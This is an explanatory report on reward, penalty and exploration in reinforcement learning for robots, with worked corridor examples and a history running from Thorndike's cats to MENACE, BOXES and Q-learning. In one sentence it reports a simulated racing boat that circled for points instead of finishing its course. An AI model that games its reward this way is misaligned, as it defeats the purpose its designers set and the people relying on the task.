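# Reward and punishment in reinforcement learning for embodied agents

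## How reward and penalty enter learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program receives a score after it acts, and a learning rule adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Unlike in supervised learning, the program gets no labelled examples of the right action, so it has to find good actions by trying them. Researchers have applied the method to backgammon, Go and robot control. This report covers embodied agents, which learn by acting through a body, either a physical robot or one in a physics simulation.

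Reinforcement learning assumes that we can express any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. Sutton and Barto (2018) call this the reward hypothesis in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. In their examples, a robot learning to walk receives reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot in a maze loses a point for every step before it escapes. A robot that collects empty cans earns a point per can and gets −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

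### A robot in a corridor

For example, a small wheeled robot might be in a corridor five tiles long, with an open stairwell to the left of tile 1 and a charger to the right of tile 5. It has two actions, rolling one tile left and rolling one tile right.

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next. Here the tile number is enough. If the floor were sometimes wet and the wheels slipped on it, the state would also have to include the wetness. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state, often by giving each action a probability. The reward function is the formula that gives the robot a number after each step. In this corridor, moving from one tile to another gives −1, reaching the charger gives +10, and going over the edge gives −10.

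An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a termination or a time limit. Termination occurs when an event, here docking or falling, ends the attempt. After termination, the robot receives no more reward, positive or negative.

Suppose the robot starts on tile 3 and rolls right three times. Its rewards are −1, −1 and +10. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones usually counted less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9 the return from tile 3 is

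G = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9² × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2

Three moves to the left give a return of −1 − 0.9 − 8.1 = −10. With γ = 0, only the first reward would count, so both directions from tile 3 would score −1 and the scores would not favor the charger over the stairs.

The value of a state is the return that the robot can expect from it under a given policy. Tile 3 has a value of 6.2 for a robot that always rolls right. For a robot that chooses its direction by tossing a coin, its value is about −4.8, because that robot wanders, incurs penalties for doing so, and falls down the stairs half the time.

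### What the learner does with the number

A robot new to the corridor has no values to go by and must estimate them. It could wait for the end of each episode, add up the return and move its estimate toward the result. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto single out as the most central and novel idea in the field, allows a correction after every step. The correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

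δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the old estimate for the state the robot has just left, r is the reward for the step, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached. The error δ is positive when the step turned out better than the old estimate implied and negative when it turned out worse. The learner adds a fraction α of this error to the old estimate, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. The final state of a terminated episode always has the value zero because no reward can follow it.

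In this example, all estimates start at zero, α = 0.5, and the robot travels from tile 3 to the charger three times.

| Estimated value | Tile 3 | Tile 4 | Tile 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first run | −0.50 | −0.50 | 5.00 |
| After the second run | −0.98 | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| After the third run | −0.31 | 3.63 | 8.75 |
| True value when always rolling right | 6.20 | 8.00 | 10.00 |

On the first run, each move between tiles counts only as a loss. On the second run, the move from tile 4 to tile 5 brings the same −1, but it now leads to a tile with an estimate of 5, so δ = −1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = +4. On the third run, the improvement reaches tile 3. The charger's effect moves back one tile per run, and the robot comes to rate a tile highly long before that tile has given any reward.

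Values alone do not steer the robot. It can use them by moving toward the highest-valued neighbouring tile, or a learning rule can adjust the policy directly. The policy-gradient method takes the direct route:

θ ← θ + α (G − b(s)) ∇ ln π(a|s, θ)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as neural network weights, and π(a|s, θ) is the probability of action a in state s. The last factor, ∇ ln π, is the direction in which a small change in θ most increases the chance of repeating the action just taken. The bracket determines how far θ moves along that direction, and whether forwards or backwards. The action becomes more likely when G exceeds b(s) and less likely when G is below it.

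The baseline b(s) can be any quantity that does not depend on the action, but it is usually the estimated value of the state, V(s). The difference G − V(s) is then called the advantage, as in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Sutton and Barto prove that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The action probabilities must sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and the baseline term cancels out. The baseline does change how much individual updates vary, which affects the speed of learning. In actor–critic methods, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, the temporal-difference error δ replaces the bracketed term.

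### Why +1 can punish and −1 can encourage

In a simplified version of the problem, the robot makes one choice, passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and the episode then ends. Each option initially has probability one half. In the simplest policy-gradient rule in Sutton and Barto, each action has a preference score, and the soft-max formula turns the scores into probabilities. After each try, the rule changes the chosen action's score by α(R − b)(1 − π), where α is the step size, R is the reward, b is a baseline, and π is the action's current probability. The other action's score moves the opposite way. In this example, α is 0.1 and both scores start at zero.

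Suppose earlier tries have averaged +3, and the robot now goes left and receives +1. With that average as the baseline b, R − b is −2, so the score for going left drops to −0.1 and the score for going right rises to +0.1. The chance of going left falls from 50% to 45%, even though the reward was positive.

Now suppose that earlier tries have averaged a reward of −5 and going left brings −1. R − b is then +4, the scores become +0.2 and −0.2, and the chance of going left rises from 50% to about 60%, even though the reward was negative.

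With b set to zero, a single reward of +1 raises the probability of the action that earned it, to about 52.5% in this example. But the expected change in an action's score is the same whatever the baseline. It is proportional to the action's probability times the gap between its own average reward and the policy's average reward. If left earns +1 and right earns +5, and the robot tries both equally often, the policy's average is +3, so left's score falls on average. Without a baseline, it falls more erratically. In Sutton and Barto's comparison on a ten-action test problem whose rewards averaged about +4, the learner without a baseline did markedly worse.

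So a reward acts as a punishment only when it is lower than the learner expected. A penalty that follows every action in a state doesn't help the robot choose among those actions. If every move from tile 2 gives a reward of −5, the penalty doesn't make any of those moves less likely. Instead, the estimated value of tile 2 falls, and the learner starts to avoid the earlier move that led there. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect a one-step choice, though it can change which behaviour is best if the robot can end an episode early.

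Something similar seems to happen in mammalian brains. Neurons that release dopamine fire in a burst when an unpredicted reward arrives. They show no burst when the animal has learned to predict the reward, and they fire below their background rate when a predicted reward fails to appear. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski showed in 1996 that the temporal-difference error reproduces this pattern. Sutton and Barto report that neuroscientists widely accept this account despite some mismatches in timing, and that dopamine's role in punishment was still disputed when they wrote.

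### Penalty, punishment, negative reinforcement and pain

Everyday speech uses these words almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion about reinforcement learning follows from it.

A penalty is a negative term that a designer writes into the reward function. It does not necessarily discourage anything. Once the corridor robot has learned the true values, moving from tile 4 to tile 5 still gives a reward of −1, but the temporal-difference error is δ = −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 0, so the learner changes nothing.

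From here on, punishment means any signal, whatever its sign, that makes the preceding behaviour less likely. It can occur without a penalty. If a robot has estimated that docking will bring 10, but it brings 0 because someone unplugged the charger, the error δ is −10. An untrained robot has the same error the first time it falls down the stairs.

Negative reinforcement is a term from psychology that people often use to mean punishment, which is nearly its opposite. Reinforcement strengthens a behaviour, and it is "negative" when it does so by stopping or preventing something unpleasant. For example, a driver fastens the seat belt to silence the chime, and does so sooner the next day. Similarly, if a robot has a wheel caught on the edge of a stairwell, it may be in a state with an estimated value of −5. Backing off brings a total reward of −1, which is better than expected, so the robot becomes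 more likely to back off next time.

Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement" for weakening as well as strengthening, which they admit conflicts with the everyday meaning. They also separate the reward signal, which defines the task, from the reinforcement signal, which directs changes in the learner. In temporal-difference methods, the reinforcement signal is δ.

These learning methods make no reference to felt pain. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain only as an analogy, and their proofs require only numbers, subtraction and an update rule. The equations would hold whether or not a machine felt anything, so they don't settle whether any machine does. A negative reward is also poor evidence of pain. In the one-step choice with an averaged baseline, a designer could add 1,000 to every reward, leaving none negative, and the robot would soon be learning exactly as before. Whether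 a trained agent comes to want reward is a separate dispute.

### What a body adds

Nothing described so far requires a body, and the corridor could equally be a board game. In a simulator, a robot that falls down the stairwell receives a reward of −10 and is reset. In a real building, the fall may destroy the robot, yet the learner still has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

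*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot modelled on the Ant, a simulated body on which researchers commonly test learning algorithms. The parts cost about 2,200 US dollars, and the robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience with each of two very different algorithms. It draws power from a wall socket so that no battery interrupts the learning, and its torso and legs are 3D-printed because exploration causes heavy wear. The motors can overheat in ways that are hard to model. A version with cheaper motors brings the price down to about 500 dollars but has more trouble with both heat and wear.

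The reward changed too. The simulated Ant receives a bonus for staying upright and a reward for forward progress. It pays a penalty for large actions and, optionally, another for large contact forces, and its episode ends when it reaches a state that the program classes as unhealthy. For the physical robot Lupu and colleagues kept only progress:

r = (p_t − p_{t−1}) · u

This is the distance moved since the last step, measured along the current target direction u. When the robot leaves a circle on the floor, u flips to point back across it, so the robot walks back and forth and nobody has to carry it to a starting line. An overhead webcam measures the position p. On hardware, every term of a reward function requires a measurement. Contact forces are available directly in a simulator but difficult to obtain on a real robot, so a contact penalty that takes one line of code in simulation may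 require extra sensors in the laboratory.

An hour of walking provides very little data by the standards of simulation. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) treats sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few trials, as a precondition for any success on hardware. Most researchers therefore train in simulation first. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how graphics processors can simulate large batches of trials in parallel, but it still advises testing the finished controller on the physical machine in stages.

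The advice is sound because a simulator never matches the real world exactly. The simulated Ant is about 75 centimetres tall and has a mass of 0.9 kilograms, which would be hard to achieve with ordinary materials; the physical version is a third of the size and heavier. Smaller assumptions also matter. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training environment assumed that the arm reaches any commanded velocity within a single step, which no real controller can do. This mismatch lowered the success rate by 20 to 25 percentage points, largely regardless of how the engineers tuned the controller. When targets were confined to the region the arm could reach, all thirty trials on the real robot succeeded, but the breakdown of energy use still differed substantially from the simulated one. An energy penalty based on the simulated figures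 would therefore penalize the robot for the wrong things.

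## From punished animals to punished machines, 1898 to 1983

The update rules described above treat punishment as negative reward. Psychologists argued for decades about whether animals learn that way, and the people who built the first learning machines drew on both sides.

### Thorndike's law and its revision

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments in which he shut hungry cats in boxes and put food outside. A cat struggled until it happened to move the latch that opened the door. On later trials it dropped the movements that had not worked and went to the latch sooner, as Dallas Baptist University's *Thorndike's Puzzle Box* describes. Because the improvement was gradual, Thorndike inferred that the successful movement had become more likely in that box, not that the cats had reasoned out the mechanism.

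Thorndike generalized this into the law of effect. In the 1911 wording, which Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces, the bond between a situation and a response strengthens when satisfaction closely follows the response and weakens when discomfort follows. Greater satisfaction or discomfort has a greater effect. This is close to a modern policy update if "situation" is read as "state" and "bond" as "action preference".

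By the early 1930s Thorndike no longer treated reward and punishment as symmetrical. He still held that reward strengthened a response directly, but he now thought punishment worked only indirectly, by making behaviour more variable. His evidence came largely from people. In a typical task, a person guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar word from several options and then heard "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made people more likely to repeat a choice, but hearing "wrong" did little to discourage them.

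The psychologist William Estes found this hard to accept. In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) recalled two objections. It was unclear why evolution should have produced two different mechanisms, and almost all of Thorndike's punishments, such as being told "wrong", had involved little or no pain.

### Suppressed but not erased

B. F. Skinner published the first relevant experiment on lever pressing in 1938. He trained rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food, a procedure called extinction. During the first ten minutes of extinction, the lever also slapped some rats on the paws each time they pressed it. These rats pressed less at first, but by the end of the second day they had pressed about as often in total as the rats that were not slapped. This agreed with Thorndike, although a slap on the paw is also a mild punishment.

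In one experiment from his 1944 monograph, Estes had three groups of rats press a bar for food that became available every four minutes. The control group and one experimental group did this for an hour, and a second experimental group did it for five hours. All three groups then had forty minutes without food, during which the experimental rats got an electric shock every time they pressed the bar. On each of the next four days, the rats had an hour with neither food nor shock.

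The control rats pressed less each day. The shocked rats almost stopped pressing during the punishment but then started again. The group with one hour of training climbed back to the control group's rate, and the group with five hours rose above it. If the shocks had weakened the habit the way withholding food does, only faster, both groups' rates should have kept falling and neither should have risen above the control group's.

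Estes suspected that the rats had learned to fear the place. In 1941, he and Skinner had found that a signal that regularly preceded an unavoidable shock interrupted whatever a rat was doing. Two further results supported the idea. Shocks given at times unrelated to lever pressing suppressed pressing in much the same way. Estes also punished rats for ten minutes, then returned some to the box for two hours with the lever removed. Those rats lost some of their fear without being able to press the lever, and they recovered far faster than rats that had stayed out of the box.

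The recovery does not always occur. Estes acknowledged that long, severe punishment could delay it indefinitely, and Solomon (1964) concluded from a review of the experiments that results depend strongly on intensity. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), hungry rats stopped pressing for food for two weeks, and only one of four resumed when the experimenters deprived them of food for longer. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trace another explanation for the recovery, when it does occur, to Azrin and Holz, who suggested in 1966 that the shock may have signaled to the rats that food was unavailable. On this account, the rats no longer had that signal once the shocks stopped, so pressing was worth trying again.

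The 1944 results show that a behaviour can vanish while the learning behind it survives, but they don't establish that punishment is always temporary. By 1967 Estes had returned to treating reward and punishment as symmetrical, though he now proposed that pain inhibits the hunger that drives pressing rather than breaking the bond itself. This theory fitted a finding that his earlier ones had handled badly: a warning of shock suppresses a response that earns food, but it can speed up a response that prevents shock. Later researchers would look for separate punishment systems in brains and build them into robots.

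### How nothing can reinforce something

Avoidance posed a different puzzle because it was unclear what reinforced it. A tone sounds in one half of a box, and a few seconds later the floor delivers a shock. If the rat jumps a barrier into the other half in time, the tone stops and no shock comes. Rats learn to do this, but a successful jump brings no food and no relief from pain, since the shock hasn't started. The only consequence seems to be the absence of a shock. That alone doesn't explain the learning, because a rat asleep in its cage also receives no shock, and this doesn't reinforce sleeping.

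O. H. Mowrer's 1947 answer combined two kinds of learning. On early trials the rat jumps too late to avoid the shock that follows the tone, so it learns to fear the tone. On later trials it jumps in time, which ends the tone and reduces the fear. This drop in fear is an actual event that immediately follows the jump, and it reinforces the jump. This is negative reinforcement, with fear as the unpleasant thing removed.

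Suppose a learner values the tone at −9, because a shock worth −10 usually follows, and values the quiet side of the box at 0. Jumping to the quiet side brings a reward of zero, but the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0 − (−9) = +9, so the learner strengthens the jump as it would if the jump had led to food.

Mowrer's theory had trouble explaining why avoidance persists. Animals that avoid every shock keep jumping long after they stop showing obvious fear, although without fear there should be no relief to maintain the habit. The numerical version explains this better. As the jump becomes reliable, the tone stops predicting shock and its value rises toward zero, so the error also shrinks toward zero and the habit persists. Rats can also learn to postpone shocks that come with no warning signal, and to explain this, Mowrer's defenders had to suppose that the passage of time becomes frightening.

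Other psychologists extended the theory to punishment, proposing that a punished rat stops pressing because it has learned to do something else that relieves its fear. Estes thought this was the weak part because nobody had directly observed the supposed replacement behaviour being learned, and shocks that stop a response quickly often teach an avoidance response very slowly.

### Pleasure and pain signals for a machine

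In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing (1948) proposed educating machines with rewards and punishments. His "pleasure–pain" machine starts with an incomplete table of what to do in each situation. When it reaches a gap, it fills in an entry at random, marks it as tentative and acts on it. A pleasure signal makes all tentative entries permanent, while a pain signal cancels them, and the machine guesses again the next time.

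The pleasure signal fixes a behaviour, while the pain signal only returns it to chance, which is close to what Thorndike had come to believe about punishment. In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing worked through examples by hand, and in one case he continued the training until the machine's organization resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory. He found the training method a little disappointing because it was not much like teaching a child. The report remained unpublished until 1968.

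In 1951 Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student at Princeton, and the physicist Dean Edmonds built a learning machine called SNARC with a few thousand dollars from the US Office of Naval Research. It had about forty artificial synapses, each with a knob that set the probability of passing a signal on. When a signal got through, a capacitor stored a charge that soon leaked away. If the operator pressed the reward button before the charge was gone, a motor turned that synapse's knob toward a higher probability, so a reward strengthened only the synapses that had recently passed a signal.

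Turing's pleasure signal fixes every tentative entry, including those that made no difference, and SNARC's button strengthened whatever had just been active, whether or not it had helped. Minsky named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem in 1961, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A chess program makes a vast number of decisions before the game is won or lost, and the problem is how to divide the credit or blame among them.

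### MENACE and its beads

Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses and always moved first. It had one box for each of 287 distinct positions (later accounts give 304). Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the player shook the box and tilted it so that one bead rolled to the front. Mirror images and rotations counted as the same position, so the opening box needed only three colours, for centre, corner and edge.

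Each colour started with four beads in the opening box, three in boxes for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. After a win, Michie added three beads of the chosen colour to every box used in the game. After a draw he added one, and after a loss he removed the bead he had picked from each box.

For example, suppose MENACE opens in the centre and its opponent takes the middle of the left side. MENACE takes the top-left corner, which threatens a diagonal, and the opponent blocks at the bottom right. MENACE then takes the top-right corner, which threatens both the top row and the other diagonal. The opponent blocks the row, so MENACE completes the diagonal at the bottom left and wins.

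| MENACE's move | Chance of the move before | Chance after the win |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Centre | 4 of 12 beads (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| 2. Top left | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| 3. Top right | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| 4. Bottom left | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

If the last box had produced either of its other two beads, a careful opponent could have forced a draw. That draw would have left the centre with 5 beads of 13, or 38%. A loss after opening in the centre would have left it with 3 of 11, or 27%. A loss after four moves affects the last box far more, because that box starts with only one bead of each colour. Once that bead is removed, the machine never makes that move from that position again.

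Michie did this deliberately. He reasoned that later moves were probably more responsible for the result, and the later boxes hold fewer beads, so their probabilities change faster. But he was guessing at responsibility from timing alone. In this game the third move created the double threat, yet every box got three beads. A bad move in a won game also gets three beads, and only many more games can correct the mistake.

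Michie also simulated a version of the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, at about a game a second. Against an opponent that moved at random, the program did not reach faultless play in either of two learning runs. Michie blamed overly strong reinforcements, saying that the program "jumped to premature conclusions" that it never fully unlearned. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games.

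He then argued that a draw should reward a player that usually loses and punish one that usually wins. His new program scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and kept a running average μ of past scores. It multiplied the odds of each chosen move by M raised to the power of the score minus μ, where M depended on how close the move was to the end of the game. With M = 2, a draw doubles the odds for a program that has always lost and halves them for one that has always won. The average has the same function as the baseline in a policy-gradient method.

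### Balancing a pole with one kind of punishment

Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers extended the idea from board games to physical control with a program called BOXES. Its task was to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right on a short track. Hu and Fellman (1994) describe the 1983 system by Barto, Sutton and Anderson as a refinement of BOXES. The 1983 system grew out of a project at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto had come to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons seek a local kind of pleasure and avoid a local kind of pain.

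In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) trained a learner to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The learner had no equations of motion. Its only information about the state of the cart and pole was which of 162 boxes that state fell in. Each box was a combination of ranges for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The reward was −1 when the pole tipped more than 12 degrees or the cart reached the end of the track, and 0 at every other step, so the learner received no reward for keeping the pole upright.

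Discounting makes this single penalty sufficient. With γ = 0.95, a fall ten steps away gives a return of about −0.63, while a fall a hundred steps away gives about −0.006. The learner therefore does better the longer it puts off the fall. If γ were 1, every attempt that ended in a fall would score −1, however long it had lasted.

The remaining problem was that thousands of steps might pass between one −1 and the next. BOXES dealt with it roughly as MENACE did, by waiting for the failure and punishing the most recent decisions hardest. The 1983 system used an actor, which chose the pushes, and a critic. Barto (1995) describes the critic as learning to anticipate reinforcing events so that the actor could learn from its predictions. The critic's learning rule came from Richard Sutton's doctoral research and also became the basis of a model of Pavlovian conditioning, the kind of learning that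 Mowrer had used to explain fear.

The critic kept one prediction for each box and sent the actor the temporal-difference error after every step. Suppose the pole passes through boxes A, B and C on its way to a fall. All predictions start at zero, each update corrects half of the error, and γ is 0.95. The actor then receives these signals:

| | Move from A to B | Move from B to C | Fall from C |
|---|---|---|---|
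| First fall | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Second fall | 0 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| Third fall | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.25 |

The first fall lowers the prediction for C to −0.5, so on the second attempt the push from B into C is punished before anything falls. As with the charger in the corridor, the effect then moves back one step per attempt.

After the third fall, the prediction for C is about −0.88. If a push then moves the pole from C back to an upright box with a prediction of zero, the error is 0 + 0 − (−0.88) = +0.88. Although the designers supplied only zeros and minus ones, the learner has obtained a reward, much as the rat does when it jumps away from the tone.

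The actor held one adjustable number for each box. That number made a push to the left or to the right more likely, while random noise kept the actor trying both. Each box also had a fading record of the last push made there, similar in purpose to the leaking charge in SNARC. The actor multiplied the critic's signal by that record, and the product set the size and direction of the change to the box's number.

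BOXES had needed 600 trials to learn to balance the pole for 72,000 time steps. The actor and critic managed over 60,000 steps, or about twenty minutes at the simulation's fifty steps a second, before finishing their hundredth trial. Part of that speed came from the designers' choice of boxes. When Anderson later replaced the boxes with neural networks that took the continuous measurements directly, learning took around 8,000 trials.

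The pole in these experiments was simulated, so a fall only required a restart. Nine years later, Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, ran the same controller on a physical pendulum. They believed it was the first reinforcement learning controller to learn on a physical pendulum in real time, and its balancing improved as it learned.

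## Learning as a search through states, from Q-learning to Go-Explore

An untrained pole balancer soon receives a penalty because the pole falls if nothing holds it up. A reward at the end of a long route is harder to find, since the learner gets no signal until it happens to get there. Whitehead (1991) analysed how long this can take and described learning in such tasks as a process in which the agent "searches the world for states that yield reward".

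Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return, and it usually has to visit unfamiliar states to find one. People often describe this loosely as looking for the state with the highest reward, but a reward can depend on the action as well as the state. In the corridor, rolling right from tile 5 gave a reward of +10, while rolling left gave −1. The learner also has to maximize the return rather than any single reward.

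### Searching a map, a policy and the world

If a robot has a model, a rule that gives the result of every action in every state, it can plan by searching through states without moving. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, can work outward from the goal, settling the nearest states first, until it has the shortest route from every state. A policy-gradient method searches through policies instead. Each setting of the network's weights is one policy, and each update moves to a slightly different one. Exploration searches the world itself for states and actions that the learner has not yet tried.

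In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) ask whether an algorithm can jump between states. A planner can work out what would happen on tile 5 and tile 2 in any order. A robot without a model has to roll from one tile to the other, and it learns only about the tiles it passes through. Simulation falls in between because a program can return a simulated robot to any state it has saved.

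### Return as a count of visits

The expected return of a policy is the reward for each state and action, multiplied by how often the policy visits them:

E[G] = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), where d(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The first sum runs over all states and actions, and the second over all time steps t from zero. P is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t, so d(s, a) is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a version of this identity that counts features of states. It reduces to a count of states when every state is its own feature.

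In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a robot that starts on tile 3 and always rolls right has discounted visit counts of 1 for tile 3, 0.9 for tile 4 and 0.81 for tile 5. Multiplying each count by the tile's reward and adding the results gives −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, the same return as before.

Once the designer has fixed the rewards, an agent can raise its return only by changing which states it visits and when. In an endless episode, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95. If the episode terminates, the agent loses the remaining visits.

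Suppose a robot stands beside a dock that pays 10 and ends the episode. It can also roll back and forth between two floor tiles, earning 1 for each move. With γ = 0.95 the loop is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

The dock is worth only 10, although its single reward is ten times larger than any other. Docking after n moves in the loop brings the total to 20 − 10 × 0.95ⁿ, which is always less than the 20 from looping forever, so the best policy never docks. If γ were below 0.9, the loop would be worth less than 10 and the robot would dock at once. A simulated racing boat later found a loop of this kind and circled for points instead of finishing the course.

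The learner is thus searching for a sequence of states with a high total reward, and that sequence may not include the move with the highest immediate reward. Discounting can also keep a robot from its goal when the reward function contains only penalties, and Georgiev and colleagues derive conditions for this failure. For example, if every move carries a penalty of 1 and γ is 0.95, driving around forever gives a total discounted penalty of 20. If the robot can reach its goal only by a move with a penalty of 25, it does better to drive around forever. Without discounting, the penalty for driving forever would be infinite, so the robot would accept the penalty of 25.

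### Q-learning

A robot that steers by the values of neighbouring tiles has to know which tile each action leads to. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, avoids this by storing a value for every action in every state. After each step it makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The bracketed term is a temporal-difference error, as before, except that the value of the next state s′ is now the value of the best action available there. The robot usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

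Because the update uses the maximum, the robot can learn about good behaviour while behaving badly. Suppose the corridor robot already has the correct values for tile 3 and rolls left from tile 4 as an experiment. The update moves the estimate for that action toward −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, where 6.2 is the value of the best action on tile 3, which is to turn back. The update is the same even if the robot then continues left and falls down the stairs.

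The estimates converge on the correct values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee doesn't determine how the robot should choose which actions to try or how long learning will take. A common choice is the ε-greedy policy, under which the robot takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

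### A reward at the goal or a cost for every action

Whitehead considered a learner whose Q-values all start at zero and which receives +1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. Until it first reaches the goal, every update computes 0 + γ × 0 and leaves the estimate at zero. All actions stay tied, so the learner chooses among them at random, no matter how long it has searched.

The cost of this depends on which way random actions tend to lead. Whitehead assumed that every action has a predictable result and can be undone, and that the proportion of actions leading away from the goal is the same everywhere except at the outer edge. The problem then becomes a random walk along a line. For a learner that starts ten steps from the goal, the average time to the first success works out as follows:

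| Greatest possible distance from the goal | Half of moves lead away | 55% of moves lead away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 310 steps | about 2,500 steps |
| 50 steps | 910 steps | about 1.1 million steps |

If moves toward and away from the goal are equally likely, search time grows in proportion to the depth of the state space. With a slight bias away from the goal, it grows exponentially. Whitehead thought such a bias was likely in many practical tasks. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will usually make no progress or move further from a working engine.

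He concluded that a robot should not have to learn alone. In one of his schemes, an observer comments on the robot's actions, and the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states, even if the comments are rare. In another, the robot learns by watching others.

Two years later, *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that changing the task's representation was enough. The designer can give the robot a reward of −1 for every action until it reaches the goal, instead of a reward for reaching it. Each update then changes an estimate, so the learner retains a trace of what it has already tried.

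For example, suppose a corridor has three tiles, with a wall to the left of tile 1 and a charger to the right of tile 3. From tile 1 the robot can only roll right. All Q-values start at zero, α and γ are both 1, and the robot takes the action with the higher value. When the two values are tied, it rolls left, a rule chosen to make the search as hard as possible.

| Step | Move | New estimate for that move |
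|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tile 1 to tile 2 | −1 |
| 2 | Tile 2 to tile 1 | −2 |
| 3 | Tile 1 to tile 2 | −1 |
| 4 | Tile 2 to tile 3 | −1 |
| 5 | Tile 3 to tile 2 | −2 |
| 6 | Tile 2 to tile 3 | −1 |
| 7 | Tile 3 to the charger | −1 |

At step 4 the robot is back on tile 2, where the estimate for rolling left is now −2 and the estimate for rolling right is still its initial zero, so it rolls right for the first time. The same thing happens on tile 3 at step 7. If the charger gave the only nonzero reward, both estimates on tile 2 would still be zero at step 4, and a robot that broke ties by rolling left would move back and forth between the first two tiles forever.

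In a corridor of 59 tiles, the same left-leaning robot reaches the charger after 175 steps, while a robot that chooses at random needs about 3,500 on average. The difference is large but not exponential, because moves in a plain corridor lead toward the goal as often as away from it. Sowerby and colleagues confirmed the penalty's advantage on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The gap in value between the best action and the next best was about 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward. A wider gap makes a small error in the estimates less likely to reverse the robot's choice.

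*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) shows that the time the penalized learner takes to first reach the goal is, at worst, proportional to n³, where n is the number of states. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a worst case that grows more slowly. The result assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and a world that doesn't change. The robot must always recognize its state, and each action must always have the same effect. The bound doesn't cover learning the shortest route, which the robot may still be far from knowing when it first reaches the goal.

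*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that changing the initial values also makes the problem tractable, without the penalty. If reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and all estimates start at 1, the first try of an action that doesn't reach the goal lowers its estimate to γ, so untried actions look better, as they do with the penalty. Both methods work because the initial estimates are optimistic, meaning at least as high as the true values. If the estimates started at −100 instead, with γ = 0.95 and a penalty of −1, the first update would raise the tried action's estimate to −1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −96, and the robot would tend to repeat that action.

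Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, acknowledges that the proofs don't directly apply to worlds that involve chance. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, a few unlucky tries can make a good action look bad, and a robot that always takes the highest-valued action may never try it again. The robot then needs some random exploration, which takes time.

An embodied agent also has a very large number of states to search. Dividing the range of each joint of a seven-jointed arm into ten positions gives ten million states, not counting speeds or anything the arm might touch. A polynomial bound that grows with the cube of the number of states would then scale with 10²¹, which is no practical help unless the learner can generalize from one state to similar ones.

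### What a map saves

Q-learning spends many of its steps moving through states it has already visited. Koenig and Simmons compared it with a version that maps where each action leads and takes the shortest known path to the next untried action. The version with the map never needs more steps, and in one family of state spaces it needs far fewer. With 101 states, the formulas give up to 62,475 steps for plain Q-learning and at most 3,974 with the map. Researchers at the time were already approximating the simple rule of going to the nearest state with an untried action, trying it, and repeating.

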